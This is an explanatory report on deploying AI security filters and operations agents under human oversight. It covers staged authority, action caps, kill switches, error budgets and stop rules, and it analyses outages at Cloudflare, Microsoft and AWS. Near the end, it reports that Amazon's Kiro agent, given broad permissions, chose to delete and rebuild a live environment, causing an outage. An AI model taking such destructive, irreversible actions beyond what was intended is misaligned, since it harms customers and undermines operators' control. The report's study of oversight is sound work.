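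NIST also suggests that malware-detection tools on these networks alert staff instead of quarantining files. For the most critical systems, it recommends considering a second communications path so that operators can still monitor and control the equipment if the first path fails. Mechanical devices can provide a last line of protection. A pressure-relief valve, for example, opens at a set pressure even if the network is down or an AI system has made an error.

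The guide recommends keeping a written record of how the organisation chose its responses to failure. It is most useful to the engineer on duty at night, who can follow a decision that plant managers made calmly, rather than guess whether it is safe to cut a connection.

### Releasing settings gradually

A useful measure of exposure to a fault is the share of traffic it reaches multiplied by how long it lasts. A fault that reaches all traffic for 190 minutes causes 190 "full-traffic minutes" of disruption. If the same fault reaches only 1% of traffic and lasts 5 minutes, it causes 0.05:

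| Fault | Share of traffic | Duration | Full-traffic minutes | Connections stopped at the example company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches everyone, slow repair | 100% | 190 minutes | 190 | 1.3 million |
| Cloudflare's December outage | 28% | 25 minutes | 7 | 49,000 |
| Caught in a first stage | 1% | 5 minutes | 0.05 | 350 |

The first exposure is 3,800 times the third because the fault reaches 100 times as much traffic and takes 38 times as long to repair. If Cloudflare's shorter figure of two hours and ten minutes is right, the first is still 2,600 times the third. The actual November outage was less severe than the top row implies, because it mainly affected customers who used bot management and was intermittent at first.

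A gradual release achieves this only if monitoring detects the fault before the first stage ends. In December, automated alerts went off about three minutes after the change. In November, an automated test first detected the fault at 11:31, 3 or 11 minutes after the start, depending on which of Cloudflare's times is correct. A five-minute stage would have been long enough in December but perhaps not in November. The monitoring also has to compare the group that received the change with everyone else, because a total failure in 1% of traffic barely changes the network-wide average.

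Releasing an update to a small group first can expose crashes but miss subtle errors. Suppose an update doubles the false-positive rate of the example company's filter from 2 to 4 in 100,000. In 1% of its traffic, false blocks would rise from two a day to four, and nobody could distinguish that increase from chance after five minutes of monitoring. Gradual release therefore cannot replace testing the model on a large sample of legitimate traffic first.

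Reversing a change also takes preparation. In November, Cloudflare's engineers took 53 minutes to restore the old file once they focused on doing so. They had to put a good file into the distribution queue by hand and force the proxies to restart. Customers then tried to log in all at once, and the backlog overloaded the dashboard from 14:40 until about 15:30. An organisation should therefore measure in advance how long a complete reversal takes, and make sure its systems can handle the rush when service returns.

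#### Whether slow release helps attackers

Gradual release slows the spread of faults, but it also delays protection. Cloudflare's incident report explains that the company sends out the feature file quickly because attackers change tactics quickly. If a rule takes half an hour to reach all customers, some of them remain exposed in the meantime.

The December outage is a poor argument for making changes quickly, though. Cloudflare was already gradually rolling out the urgent change, which let the firewall inspect larger requests. It caused the outage by instantly turning off a testing tool, a change that could have waited. In its repair plan, Cloudflare concedes that being able to change settings almost instantly is useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

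The example company can estimate the cost of releasing a new rule gradually. Suppose the rule applies to 1% of traffic for the first 5 minutes, 10% for the next 10, 50% for the next 15, and then all traffic. The average connection gets the new protection 21 minutes late. If the rule would stop 10 hostile connections a day, the delay lets through an average of about 0.15 attacks, at a cost of $7,400. A 190-minute outage would cost about $66 million at $50 per stopped connection. The delay is therefore worth accepting if an instant release has more than about a 1 in 9,000 chance of causing such an outage. At $1 per stopped connection, the break-even chance is about 1 in 180.

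During a mass attack, the company should shorten the stages. If the rule would stop 10,000 hostile connections a day, the break-even chance of failure at $50 per connection rises to about one in nine, and few organisations release changes that are so likely to fail. The company should still keep the old settings ready and check that each server can read the new ones, since both precautions take seconds. In November, checking the file's length and keeping the previous version would have been enough to prevent the crash.

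Frequent updates can overlap. The Cloudflare service that runs customers' programs started more than 50 releases in one week, many of which overlapped. A feature file rebuilt every five minutes could move through the network in the same way, with each new version starting before the previous one had finished. The model would always run slightly behind the latest data, but the delay would not keep growing.

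Releasing changes to free customers first may be unfair, because they have the least influence over Cloudflare and are the first to be affected by its faults. They also get new protections first, which may be a reasonable exchange, but a company that tests every change on the same branch office should tell the staff there that it does so.

### Limiting what a wrong action can reach

Gradual release limits the harm from new settings. Even with good settings, a model or agent will make wrong decisions, and its operator can also limit the harm from each one.

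One way to limit the harm from errors is to choose the narrowest action that would stop the suspected attack. A filter can refuse a single request, block the address it came from or block that address's whole network. If 300 employees of a client share one internet address and one of them has an infected laptop, blocking only the laptop's session avoids cutting off the other 299, who would lose access if the filter blocked the address.

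Automatic expiry limits how long a mistake lasts, as in Microsoft's time-limited device isolation. Suppose each of the example company's 200 daily false blocks puts a different address on a block list. If nobody complains and nothing expires, the list will contain 6,000 legitimate addresses after 30 days. If each block expires after a day, the number stays at about 200. Attackers can wait for a block to expire and try again, so the system should block them again when the suspicious behaviour returns, for longer each time.

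Some assets are too important for the system to act on automatically. A company might exclude its DNS servers and emergency accounts, and a hospital might also exclude its patient monitors. An intruder who takes over an excluded server will stay connected until a person intervenes, so the exclusion list should be short and an alert about anything on it should page someone at any hour.

#### Caps on the number of actions

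An outage on 20 February 2026 is an especially strong argument for a cap, because one of Cloudflare's own reliability repairs caused it. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new clean-up task for customers who bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare. Staff had been removing unwanted blocks of addresses by hand, and the task was supposed to do this automatically and more safely. Its database query included a setting to select blocks awaiting deletion, but the setting's value was left empty. The database treated the query as a request for every block, and the task began deleting them all.

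It removed about 1,100 blocks, a quarter of the total, in the 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it. Websites and services on those addresses became unreachable. The task worked through customers one after another instead of all at once, which is why three-quarters of the blocks survived. Some customers restored their own service from the dashboard, but the task had also deleted the settings for about 300 blocks, and engineers did not finish restoring those until 23:03. (The post gives the total duration as 6 hours and 7 minutes, but its own timeline adds up to 5 hours and 7 minutes.)

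The task was deleting about 22 blocks a minute. If the system had stopped it after 20 deletions and asked for a person's approval, the outage would have been over in the first minute, with 20 blocks to restore. Tuber and Trumic report that Cloudflare plans a *circuit breaker* of this kind to halt changes that happen too fast or too broadly. Cloudflare also plans to save copies of the working settings so it can quickly restore one customer or all of them.

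A cap needs to limit both the rate of actions and their total number. If the only limit is one deletion a minute, a task that runs unnoticed overnight could still delete several hundred blocks. The organisation can base both limits on its busiest legitimate day. If staff have never removed more than 12 blocks in a day, a task that removes 20 is either broken or doing something unusual enough to check.

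If a traffic filter is capped at blocking 1,000 connections a minute, an attacker can send 1,000 obvious attacks and follow them with the real one. When the filter reaches its cap, it should therefore switch to simple fixed rules instead of letting everything through. When a tool reaches its cap on containment actions, such as disabling accounts, it should keep the existing restrictions in place while a person decides whether to let it take more actions.

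#### Kill switches and independent fallbacks

A kill switch lets staff stop an AI system without waiting for a repair. The December outage shows that the switch can itself cause a failure, so engineers should test it on every kind of rule or action it might have to stop. They should also reserve it for emergencies. Turning off an unused testing tool in December was routine work, and a gradual release would have revealed the bug on a small share of traffic.

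The organisation needs to decide what takes over when the AI system is switched off. NIST recommends considering whether the need to keep operating during an incident conflicts with the ability to disable a system automatically. If the example company switches off its filter, fixed firewall rules could stop known attacks while staff review the riskiest connections. If it switches off an AI agent that manages access rights, technicians have to grant access themselves, which they may find difficult after a year of leaving it to the agent.

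A fallback also has to be independent of whatever has failed. At 13:05 on 18 November, Cloudflare's engineers moved two of its services to an older version of the proxy. This reduced the damage, but the older version used the same faulty file and had problems of its own. A second AI filter would offer similarly limited protection if it received its settings from the same database as the first.

Some of Cloudflare's customers had a more independent fallback: sending visitors directly to their own servers. *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), from Cisco's network-monitoring service ThousandEyes, found that the first of them switched at about 11:48, when Cloudflare publicly acknowledged the problem. X switched at around 13:40 and stayed available from then on, but its connections became much slower in some places because visitors no longer reached a nearby Cloudflare site. The delay from Tokyo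 rose from about 1 millisecond to 112.

These customers also gave up Cloudflare's protection against bots and attacks. In effect they failed open, and some may not have decided how to replace the missing defences. Krebs on Security (2025) lists questions for companies to answer afterwards, including who approved the emergency changes, whether anyone set up new services "just for now" and whether there is a plan to undo them.

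ThousandEyes recommends deciding in advance when to switch. The example company might switch after 30 minutes of confirmed failure, if its own servers can carry the traffic and have basic firewall rules and request limits. It should also decide when to switch back. After Cloudflare's repair, some customers returned within hours, while others stayed away for a day or more to see whether the repair would hold.

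## Moving from observation to automatic action in stages

A company that has prepared for its filter's mistakes can also limit their number by having the filter only observe traffic at first, then expanding what it is allowed to do as evidence comes in. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with other national cyber agencies, recommends increasing AI agents' access and autonomy in phases, an approach that also suits a traffic filter.

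### Four stages of authority

The example company could release its filter like this:

| Stage | Evidence needed to advance | Event that sends it back | Who approves the advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode on all traffic | Four weeks of results, with false blocks well under 200 a day and at least 60% of the agreed test attacks caught | A change of model or cut-off restarts the four weeks | Head of security |
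| Recommendations to staff | Analysts can explain most of the recommendations they refuse, and the help desk can undo a block within an hour | Analysts find far more false alarms than shadow mode predicted | Head of network operations |
| Automatic blocking on a few low-consequence assets | At most 19 false blocks in four weeks | Five false blocks in a day, or more than 28 in four weeks | Head of network operations, with the manager of each group to be added |
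| Automatic blocking more widely, one group at a time | The same test for each new group | About 240 false blocks in a day across the company, or more than 5,600 in four weeks | The same people, for each new group |

Suppose that in four weeks of shadow mode the filter would have blocked 4,480 connections. Staff check a random 500 of them and find that 313 were legitimate. That implies about 2,800 false blocks in total, give or take 190, or about 100 a day, which is half the company's limit. Staff can judge these cases fairly well because each connection went ahead and they can see what it did next. About three days of traffic would supply 500 blocks to check, but such a short period would probably miss the month-end payroll run.

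In the second stage, the filter lets the connection through and recommends blocking the source, because it can't hold the connection open while an analyst decides. The analysts' refusals are useful because they add facts that the traffic doesn't contain, such as that a supplier tests the ordering system every Thursday. AAA Washington, a motoring organisation, began this way with a product from the security company Darktrace, with an operator approving each action. The drawback is delay. In another case Darktrace describes, its software recommended blocking a device that was downloading a malicious program, but the customer's settings required staff to approve the block first. Darktrace has an interest in publicising such cases because it sells the automatic version, but a company with nobody on duty at night still shouldn't stay at this stage for long.

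*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the first automatic actions have a target that is frequent, reversible and automatically testable. The company might choose its guest wireless network and its test servers, which together carry 50,000 legitimate connections a day. Its limit of 2 in 100,000 then allows one false block a day, or 28 in four weeks. If the filter makes 19 or fewer false blocks in those four weeks, it passes, and the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is within the limit. A filter as good as the shadow results suggest would average 14 false blocks over the same period and pass about 92% of the time.

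That stage reveals little about missed attacks. If attacks are spread evenly over the network, these assets receive about 14 attacks in four weeks, too few to check a 60% detection rate. These assets also carry no payroll or payment traffic, so the company should add the remaining groups separately and leave the payments server until last. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook on systems that learn by trial and error, adds that full deployment should wait until engineers have tested the monitoring and the procedure for reversing the release.

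A system should need a person's approval to move to a later stage, but not to move back. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a system of agents that repairs Microsoft's cloud network. If its failure rate for one kind of incident passes a threshold, it automatically drops to a lower level of authority for that kind only. If failures rise across all kinds, the whole system can return to giving advice. Malik also lists automatic promotion among the system's features, which is hard to reconcile with the agencies' guidance. That guidance calls for controls to stop an agent approved for low-risk tasks from moving on to riskier ones by itself. The agencies' position seems safer, because a mistaken promotion exposes more people to an unproven system, while a mistaken demotion takes some staff time.

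### What shadow mode leaves out

Nobody reacts to a block that never happens. Microsoft runs into this with its report-only mode for sign-in policies, which records what a policy would have done. If the policy would have asked for a second factor, the log says "user action required", because the user never saw the request. An administrator can count those sign-ins but can't tell how many of the people would have found their phone and got in. (Report-only mode can still disturb people. Microsoft warns that some of these policies repeatedly prompt users of Macs and phones to choose a device certificate.)

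Blocked people and programs also try again. A blocked program may try to reconnect every second, so an error counted once in shadow mode can lead to hundreds of false blocks in live use.

Attackers react too. *Following Their Footsteps* (DeKoven et al., 2018) describes an experiment on Instagram with services that sell likes and follows by operating their customers' accounts. The researchers divided accounts into ten groups. Instagram blocked follows above a daily threshold in one group, removed them a day later in another, and left a third alone as a control. The services responded to blocking at once, cutting their activity to just below the threshold and then probing it. They never responded to the delayed removals, even when Instagram later extended these to 90% of accounts. One service took three weeks to react to blocked likes, and all the services eventually moved their likes to other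 networks to escape the blocking.

DeKoven and colleagues conclude that delayed action works better in the long run because it gives abusers less to learn from. That is good advice against fake followers, but an intruder may need only minutes, so the example company has to block immediately and accept that attackers will learn from it. The three-week lag is a reason not to shorten the four-week trial. A trial on the guest network also lets attackers practise against the filter before it protects anything important, so the company should watch for people who seem to be testing it.

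Unlike shadow mode, automatic blocking also prevents the company from seeing what a blocked connection would have done. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat describes a fraud model at the payments company Stripe that was retrained a year after the first and performed much worse, both in tests and in live use. Manapat attributes this mainly to the first model's blocking, which had distorted the data used to train the second.

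Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that the distortion can be as large as a model's settings permit, even if nobody changes their behaviour in response. Their example can be pictured as a lender that accepts only a tenth of applicants, although all of them would repay. When the lender retrains its model on the people it accepted, the model becomes as confident as it can be in rejecting the rest. A filter that blocks a harmless backup program could keep blocking it for the same reason.

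Manapat's remedy is to let a random 5% of the suspicious payments through. Suppose 100,000 payments score above the cut-off, Stripe lets 5,000 of them through, and 4,000 of those turn out to be fraudulent. Precision is then about 80%, which means about 80,000 of the 100,000 high-scoring payments are fraudulent. If another 10,000 fraudulent payments scored below the cut-off, the model flags about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%. Stripe can lower the cost by letting through more of the borderline payments and very few of the obvious frauds, then weighting each payment to correct for the uneven sampling.

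Releasing a random 5% of blocked traffic would be expensive for the example company. Its filter stops 60 attacks a day, so about three a day would get through, at an assumed cost of $50,000 each. The company would do better to use random release only on its test servers and have staff investigate a random sample of blocks elsewhere.

### An error budget for wrongful blocks

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, use an *error budget* to decide when errors should change what a team does. They set a target for the share of requests that should succeed, and the remainder is the budget. In *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a service with a 99.9% target receives a million requests in four weeks, so its budget is 1,000 errors. If the service exceeds its budget, the team halts all releases except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service meets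 the target again. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team must investigate and fix the root cause.

The example company's limit of 200 false blocks a day gives it a budget of 5,600 over four weeks. Any incident that causes more than 1,120 false blocks would trigger an investigation. The rest of Google's policy needs some changes.

Reducing the filter's authority by one stage is a better response than halting releases. A halt would achieve little, because almost every update to a security filter counts as a security fix. The cause may also be a change in the company's traffic, which a halt would not undo.

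Thurgood's policy also lets a team continue other work if a company-wide network fault caused the errors. The company should count such errors too, because its limit covers component failures as well as misjudgements.

A filter running exactly at its limit would exceed its budget in nearly half of all four-week periods by chance, so the company needs some warning before the budget runs out. Google Cloud describes a graduated policy for a service that normally uses half its budget, as the company's filter does at 100 false blocks a day. An automatic alert comes first, then the engineers ask the developers for help. The engineers block releases only when the 30-day budget has run out and nobody has found the cause. The company could alert its analysts when the filter uses a quarter of its budget in five days instead of the expected fourteen.

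If the filter stays at half its error limit for several months, the company can use the remaining margin to lower the cut-off and catch more attacks, which is worth doing given the company's cost figures.

### When to stop within a day

Four weeks is too long to wait if the filter suddenly goes wrong. For the guest network and test servers, where the limit is one false block a day, the company can work out how many in a single day would be suspicious. If false blocks happen independently at an average of one a day, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly *k*:

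*P*(*k*) = e⁻¹ / *k*!

The chances of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 false blocks in a day add up to 0.368 × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24), or 99.6%. A filter right at its limit would therefore produce five or more on only about 0.4% of days, roughly one day in 270. At the rate measured in shadow mode, half a false block a day, this would happen about once in 16 years, so five in a day is a reasonable signal to stop.

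The signal works best for large failures. If the true rate jumped to five a day, the signal would go off on 56% of days. If the rate doubled to two a day, the signal would go off on about 5% of days and take 19 days on average. The four-week budget of 28 would run out before then, so the company needs both rules.

The guest network's figure of five false blocks in a day also can't be scaled up in proportion to the limit. Across the whole network, where the limit is 200 a day, chance variation is relatively smaller, so about 240 false blocks in a day would be as unusual as five on the guest network. Scaling in proportion would give 200 times five, or 1,000.

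#### Bursts from a shared cause

Many false blocks will have a common cause, but the calculation treats them as independent. Suppose a printer's software opens five connections whenever it looks for an update, and the filter blocks all five. If this happens once every five days on average, the company still averages one false block a day. But because one update check is enough to cause five false blocks, five or more now occur on 18% of days, about 50 times the share calculated by assuming independence.

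Quiet periods are also misleading when errors come in bursts. If errors were independent, a filter running at its limit would go a week without any false blocks only about once in 1,100 weeks, so such a week would be strong evidence that the filter was doing better than its limit. If errors came in bursts of five, a quarter of all weeks would have no false blocks, so one such week would be much weaker evidence.

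The company can use its shadow-mode records to count the false blocks each day would have produced and check how often the stop signal would have gone off. When the signal goes off in live use, staff should first check whether the blocks share a cause. If one program accounts for all five, staff can exempt that program, within limits that an attacker couldn't exploit, and leave the rest of the filter running. If the causes look unrelated, or nobody can find them within an hour, the filter should go back to making recommendations.

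#### Blocks that nobody reports

All these rules need a count of false blocks, but a blocked visitor may leave without reporting the error. Sardine, a company that sells fraud-prevention software, describes a false positive as an error that the system is designed to hide. If only one affected person in four contacts the help desk, a filter that makes four false blocks a day will appear to be at its limit of one. A notice telling visitors whom to call might raise the share who complain and double the week's reports, even though the filter had become no worse. Instagram received only a handful of complaints from legitimate users during DeKoven and colleagues' experiment, but that doesn't establish how many were affected.

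Sardine recommends combining several imperfect methods, including looking for blocked users who later return and behave normally and surveying people about refused transactions. A simpler method is possible on the guest network, where the company expects only one or two blocks a day, including correct ones. Staff can investigate every block and see what share of the false ones was reported. Across the whole network, they would have to investigate a random sample. The reporting share found among guests may not hold for employees, who have more reason to complain.

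### The acceptance statement

Before the filter blocks anything by itself, the company should write down what it has accepted. Thurgood's policy is a good model because it names its author, reviewer and approver, and gives a date for revisiting it. For the company's third stage, the statement could fit on one page:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Decision covered | The filter, version 4.2, may block single connections without a person's approval. It may not block addresses, accounts or devices. |
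| Scope | Guest wireless network and test servers, about 50,000 legitimate connections a day. |
| Error limits | At most 2 in 100,000 legitimate connections blocked, or 28 in any four weeks, including blocks caused by faulty software or settings. At least 60% of attacks caught in the agreed test set. |
| Evidence | Shadow mode on all traffic, 5 October to 1 November 2026: about 100 false blocks a day, from a checked sample of 500 blocks. Test set: 64% of attacks caught. Recommendations to staff, 2 to 29 November. Not yet known: how users and attackers respond to blocking. |
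| Failure mode | If new settings fail, keep the last working ones. If the filter produces no score, let the connection through, label it "not scored" and rely on the fixed firewall rules. |
| Stop rule | Return to recommendations after five false blocks in a day, or more than 28 in four weeks. If one program caused all five, staff may exempt it instead. The engineer on duty may stop the filter at any time. Only the owner may restart it. |
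| How we count | Staff investigate every block within one working day. An unresolved case counts as false. |
| Owner | Elena Marsh, head of network operations. The chief information officer settles disputes about the count. |
| Review date | 8 February 2027. Automatic blocking ends that day unless the owner renews it. |
| Events that reopen this decision | A new model version or cut-off; new traffic, such as a new office or major application; a new kind of attack, or signs that someone is provoking blocks deliberately. |

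Counting unresolved cases as false makes the filter look slightly worse than it is, but counting them as correct would reward staff for not investigating. The permission ends automatically so that a missed review does not extend it.

The detection rate is the weakest item because the test set contains only old attacks. The company can only promise to reconsider when a new kind of attack appears.

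### Approving a new version

A new version of a model may keep the old name but behave quite differently. Zhao and colleagues argue that permission to act should lapse when the evidence, the interface or the operating conditions change materially. Microsoft applies a strict form of this rule to its phased rollout of sign-in policies, ending the rollout if anyone edits what the policy requires of users while it is under way.

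Repeating every stage would take the example company about three months, which is too long for a product that changes monthly. The company can save most of that time by running the new version in shadow mode alongside the old one and checking only the connections on which they disagree. Microsoft similarly recommends testing changes to a sign-in policy by running an edited copy in report-only mode alongside the active policy.

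Suppose the old version blocks 160 connections a day, the new one would block 170, and they agree on 130. Staff then have 70 disagreements a day to check. Of the 30 connections that only the old version blocks, 20 are legitimate and 10 are attacks. Of the 40 that only the new version would block, 35 are legitimate and 5 are attacks. The new version would therefore make 115 false blocks a day instead of 100 and catch 55 attacks instead of 60. It stays within the company's limit, but the company has no reason to install it. Cisco's method of keeping the false-positive rate steady between versions wouldn't have revealed the drop in attacks caught.

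If the comparison is favourable, the new version can run on the guest network for a week before it replaces the old one elsewhere. The company's contract should also require the supplier to announce new versions, because the company can't re-approve a change it doesn't know about.

Some changes are too frequent to go through these stages one by one. Cloudflare's bot filter, for example, gets a new data file every five minutes, or 288 a day. In such cases, a company has to approve the process that produces the files, including the automatic checks on each one, and review that approval if the process changes. It also needs a faster process for emergencies. It might let the engineer on duty add a blocking rule for 24 hours during an attack, after which the rule expires or goes through the normal stages.

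### What staged releases have achieved so far

Microsoft's phased rollout is the clearest published procedure. Its agent divides a company's staff into five phases, starting with small groups where a mistake would matter least. An administrator decides when to advance, while the original policy continues to run in report-only mode for everyone so that the company keeps collecting comparable data. If the success rate falls below 90%, the new policy returns to report-only mode. That threshold is loose because, in a company of 2,000 people who sign in equally often, a policy that wrongly blocked 5% of them could pass all five phases and lock out 100. Microsoft doesn't report how often rollouts stop or how many people they have locked out.

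Malik reports that the agents on Microsoft's cloud network resolve over 90% of incidents in well-understood categories on their own, in minutes instead of hours. They take unnecessary action in fewer than 5% of cases, and none of these affected customers. To advance to the next stage, the agents must meet thresholds for success, unnecessary actions, reversals and human overrides over a sustained period. Malik doesn't publish the thresholds or the number of incidents, so another operator can copy the procedure but not the numbers. An unnecessary-action rate just under 5% would be far too high for a tool that locked people out. It was tolerable here probably because the network had spare equipment and the agents could reverse their actions.

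Few other systems have got that far. Zhao and colleagues examined 22 systems that use language models to help run online services. Fourteen only advised people, six could investigate but not change anything, and two could make changes within tight restrictions. Neither of those two had been tested in a controlled comparison in live use.

Telecom companies describe their progress with a scale from TM Forum, an industry body. At Level 4, networks run with minimal human intervention. NGMN, an alliance of mobile operators, reports in *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026) that most operators are at Level 2 or 3, where people still at least approve actions. RCR Wireless' *The Agentic Network* (2026) quotes Cisco's Tom Foottit as saying most of his customers want to check a recommendation before implementing it.

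Operators that have gone further started with narrow tasks. Rakuten Symphony reports that its sister company Rakuten Mobile reached Level 4 for saving energy in its radio network, cutting energy use by about 20% without affecting customers' experience. TM Forum reports that the Indonesian operator IOH resolves nearly 40% of alarms and incidents without human intervention, but does not say how many of these IOH resolved wrongly. Both are success stories from organisations with an interest in the subject, and neither task involves deciding whose access to block.

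Operators may overstate their automation levels. Fierce Network's *How automated are operator networks today* (2026) reports that executives at Blue Planet, which sells automation software, consider many large operators far less advanced than they claim in public. Blue Planet has a commercial interest in this view, but a buyer who hears that a network runs at "Level 3.7" should still ask which actions the network takes without approval and how many of them staff had to reverse last month.

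## Why limits are often undefined until after an incident

The example company could put its error limit, stop rule and owner on a single page after a month of shadow mode. A common complaint is that real organisations write no such page until something goes wrong. Puthiyamadam, commenting on a survey of US business leaders in Insurance Business' *Widening ‘AI proof gap’ exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm*, says of new technology that "guardrails come after an incident occurs - not before". Nobody seems to have measured how often this is true of error limits. Three incidents at Microsoft and Amazon fit the complaint only in part, because any changes the companies have since announced were reviews and approvals rather than error limits.

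### What the surveys measure

The closest figures come from ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems. In one of its polls, only 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly, and 56% did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system during a security incident. An organisation in that position would struggle to enforce a stop rule, such as limiting the AI to recommendations after five false blocks in a day. But it could still have a written limit, and some respondents may not be the people who would know.

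Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026) found that 78% of the 950 senior business leaders surveyed lacked strong confidence that they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days. Such an audit would cover much more than error limits, and Grant Thornton has an interest in the result because it sells advice to businesses.

None of these figures measures the share of organisations that set an error limit before release, and no regulator appears to have published that share. There is therefore little evidence that limits are often undefined until after an incident. A better survey would record when a system first acted without approval and when somebody signed the document that set its limit.

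An organisation may also have a limit that it doesn't publish. Vendors do set some limits, such as Microsoft's 99% precision for containment actions and its 10% pause for new sign-in policies, but they have a reason to keep others private. If attackers knew that a mail filter withdrew any rule after 500 complaints, they could arrange that many to remove a rule that blocked them.

### A week of quarantined mail

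On 5 February 2026, Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, began quarantining legitimate messages as suspected phishing. Microsoft's alert to customers, *EX1227432* (2026), attributes the problem to an updated rule for judging the web addresses in messages. Microsoft had updated the rule to catch more sophisticated spam and phishing. The incident lasted about seven and a half days, until 14:00 UTC on 12 February. By then Microsoft had released the quarantined messages, but some had arrived days late.

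Machine learning probably did not cause the incident. According to the news report *Microsoft: Anti-phishing rules mistakenly blocked emails, Teams messages* (2026), Microsoft traced it to a software error and faulty heuristic rules (rules of thumb, such as treating a link as suspicious if it closely imitates a bank's address). Together, these flagged thousands of legitimate web addresses and stopped people opening links in Teams. Microsoft's explanation doesn't mention a model, but it doesn't rule out that one helped produce the rules.

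IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails* (2026) reports that in an earlier case, in May 2025, a machine-learning model wrongly marked messages from Gmail as spam. It also lists three other incidents since June 2024 in which Exchange Online wrongly stopped legitimate messages or links. Microsoft therefore had four earlier occasions to publish a limit, which suggests that one bad incident may not be enough to make a company do so.

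Microsoft promised after the incident to review its process for introducing these rules, so it already had one. It has not disclosed whether that process limited how many legitimate messages a new rule could quarantine. The review aims to reduce similar false positives while Microsoft continues to adapt to new kinds of phishing. The alert includes neither a target for that reduction nor the number of messages affected, so customers will not be able to tell whether the next faulty rule does less harm than this one.

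*Microsoft's Exchange Online quarantines legitimate emails mistakenly flagged as phishing* (Okemwa, 2026) reports that, during the incident, Microsoft blamed the false positives on "ever-evolving criteria" for suspicious mail. Changing criteria are a good reason to set a fixed error limit, because the limit is then the one thing that stays the same from rule to rule.

### Accounts locked by false alerts

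In April 2025, Microsoft's sign-in service, Entra, locked users out because it wrongly treated their passwords as leaked. Many administrators suspected a new tool for detecting leaked credentials, MACE Credential Revocation. TechRadar reports that the owners of the affected accounts used those passwords nowhere else. One administrator had about half a dozen blocked accounts whose owners had little in common. All of these accounts used multi-factor authentication, and Entra had recorded no suspicious sign-ins for any of them.

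The timing also suggested that the tool was the cause. The administrator who wrote for Office 365 for IT Pros found that the tool had appeared in his organisation's system at 05:00:42 UTC on 19 April. At 05:01 the tool cancelled his account's existing sign-ins, and Entra blocked him.

Microsoft said that cancelling wrongly logged sign-in tokens had set off false alerts, which is compatible with the administrators' suspicion. Microsoft may well have used the new tool to cancel the tokens, in which case the administrators were right about the software but wrong about the fault. This is a guess, because the published statements don't mention the tool.

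Before the incident, customers had policies that automatically blocked an account when Entra rated it as high risk. Those policies worked as intended, but they acted on false information. Afterwards, Microsoft corrected the logging, notified affected customers and said it had dealt with the problem. In its statements, Microsoft did not announce a new safeguard or a limit on false alerts.

A cap on simultaneous lockouts might have helped, but only if Microsoft had applied it across its customers. The administrator who wrote the account had one blocked user, which is too few to trip any sensible cap within one organisation. Microsoft could have seen the same alert appearing at many customers within a few hours.

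### The Kiro agent and the deleted environment

The third case involves an AI agent with permission to change live systems. In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, a service that shows Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers their cloud spending, was unavailable for about 13 hours in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make certain changes, and it chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on. AWS treated such tools as an extension of their user and gave them the same permissions. Such a change would normally have needed a second person's approval, but in this case the engineers did not need it.

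Amazon replied that the cause was "user error" in the form of misconfigured access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless someone changes that setting. Amazon described the event as extremely limited and said it had received no customer inquiries about it.

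The two accounts differ more on how to classify the incident than on what happened. Excessive permissions allowed the agent to delete the environment, and according to the Financial Times' sources, the agent chose to do so. A person with the same permissions could also have deleted it, but might have tried a smaller repair first. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no error rates for people or agents. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) includes both accounts without a judgment on which is correct.

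The Financial Times also reported an outage involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon calls the claim that this event affected AWS "entirely false".

Afterwards, AWS required peer review for access to production systems, the ones customers use, and gave staff more training. The review requirement doesn't specify how many wrong changes are acceptable, so it isn't an error limit. For an irreversible change such as deleting a live environment, review is probably better than a numerical limit, provided AWS checks how many bad changes its reviewers catch.

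In a later statement about outages on its retail website, Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. This is consistent with the AWS measure, which covers access to production with or without AI. Amazon said only one of the retail incidents involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have.

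### Unknown attack rates and costs

All three cases come from companies that had a public failure. An organisation whose limit stopped a bad rule within an hour would probably never make the news, so the cases can't show how common missing limits are. They can help test the reasons people give for not having limits, and the two that fit best are divided responsibility and unseen errors.

Engineers often point out that they don't know how common attacks are or what a missed one costs. This makes it hard to set a limit on missed attacks or use the cost rule, but it is a weak reason to have no limit on false positives. The example company based its limit of 200 false blocks a day on the number its help desk could reverse, without knowing anything about attackers.

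Microsoft also handles far more legitimate mail than it needs to measure a false-positive rate. Google measured this rate for Gmail and reported publicly that 0.05% of legitimate mail went to the spam folder. So if Exchange Online had no limit, a lack of data can't explain why.

The explanation is more convincing for Kiro, which Amazon had launched only in July 2025. After five months, nobody could have had a good estimate of how often the agent would delete something important. But AWS didn't need an estimate to require a second person's approval for deletions, and it reportedly already required such approval for ordinary changes.

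The harm from errors is harder for a vendor to estimate than the error rate. A quarantined newsletter does its recipient no harm, while a quarantined contract may lose a company the deal. A vendor such as Microsoft can't easily tell the two apart. The customer can, but doesn't choose the quarantine rule.

### Divided ownership

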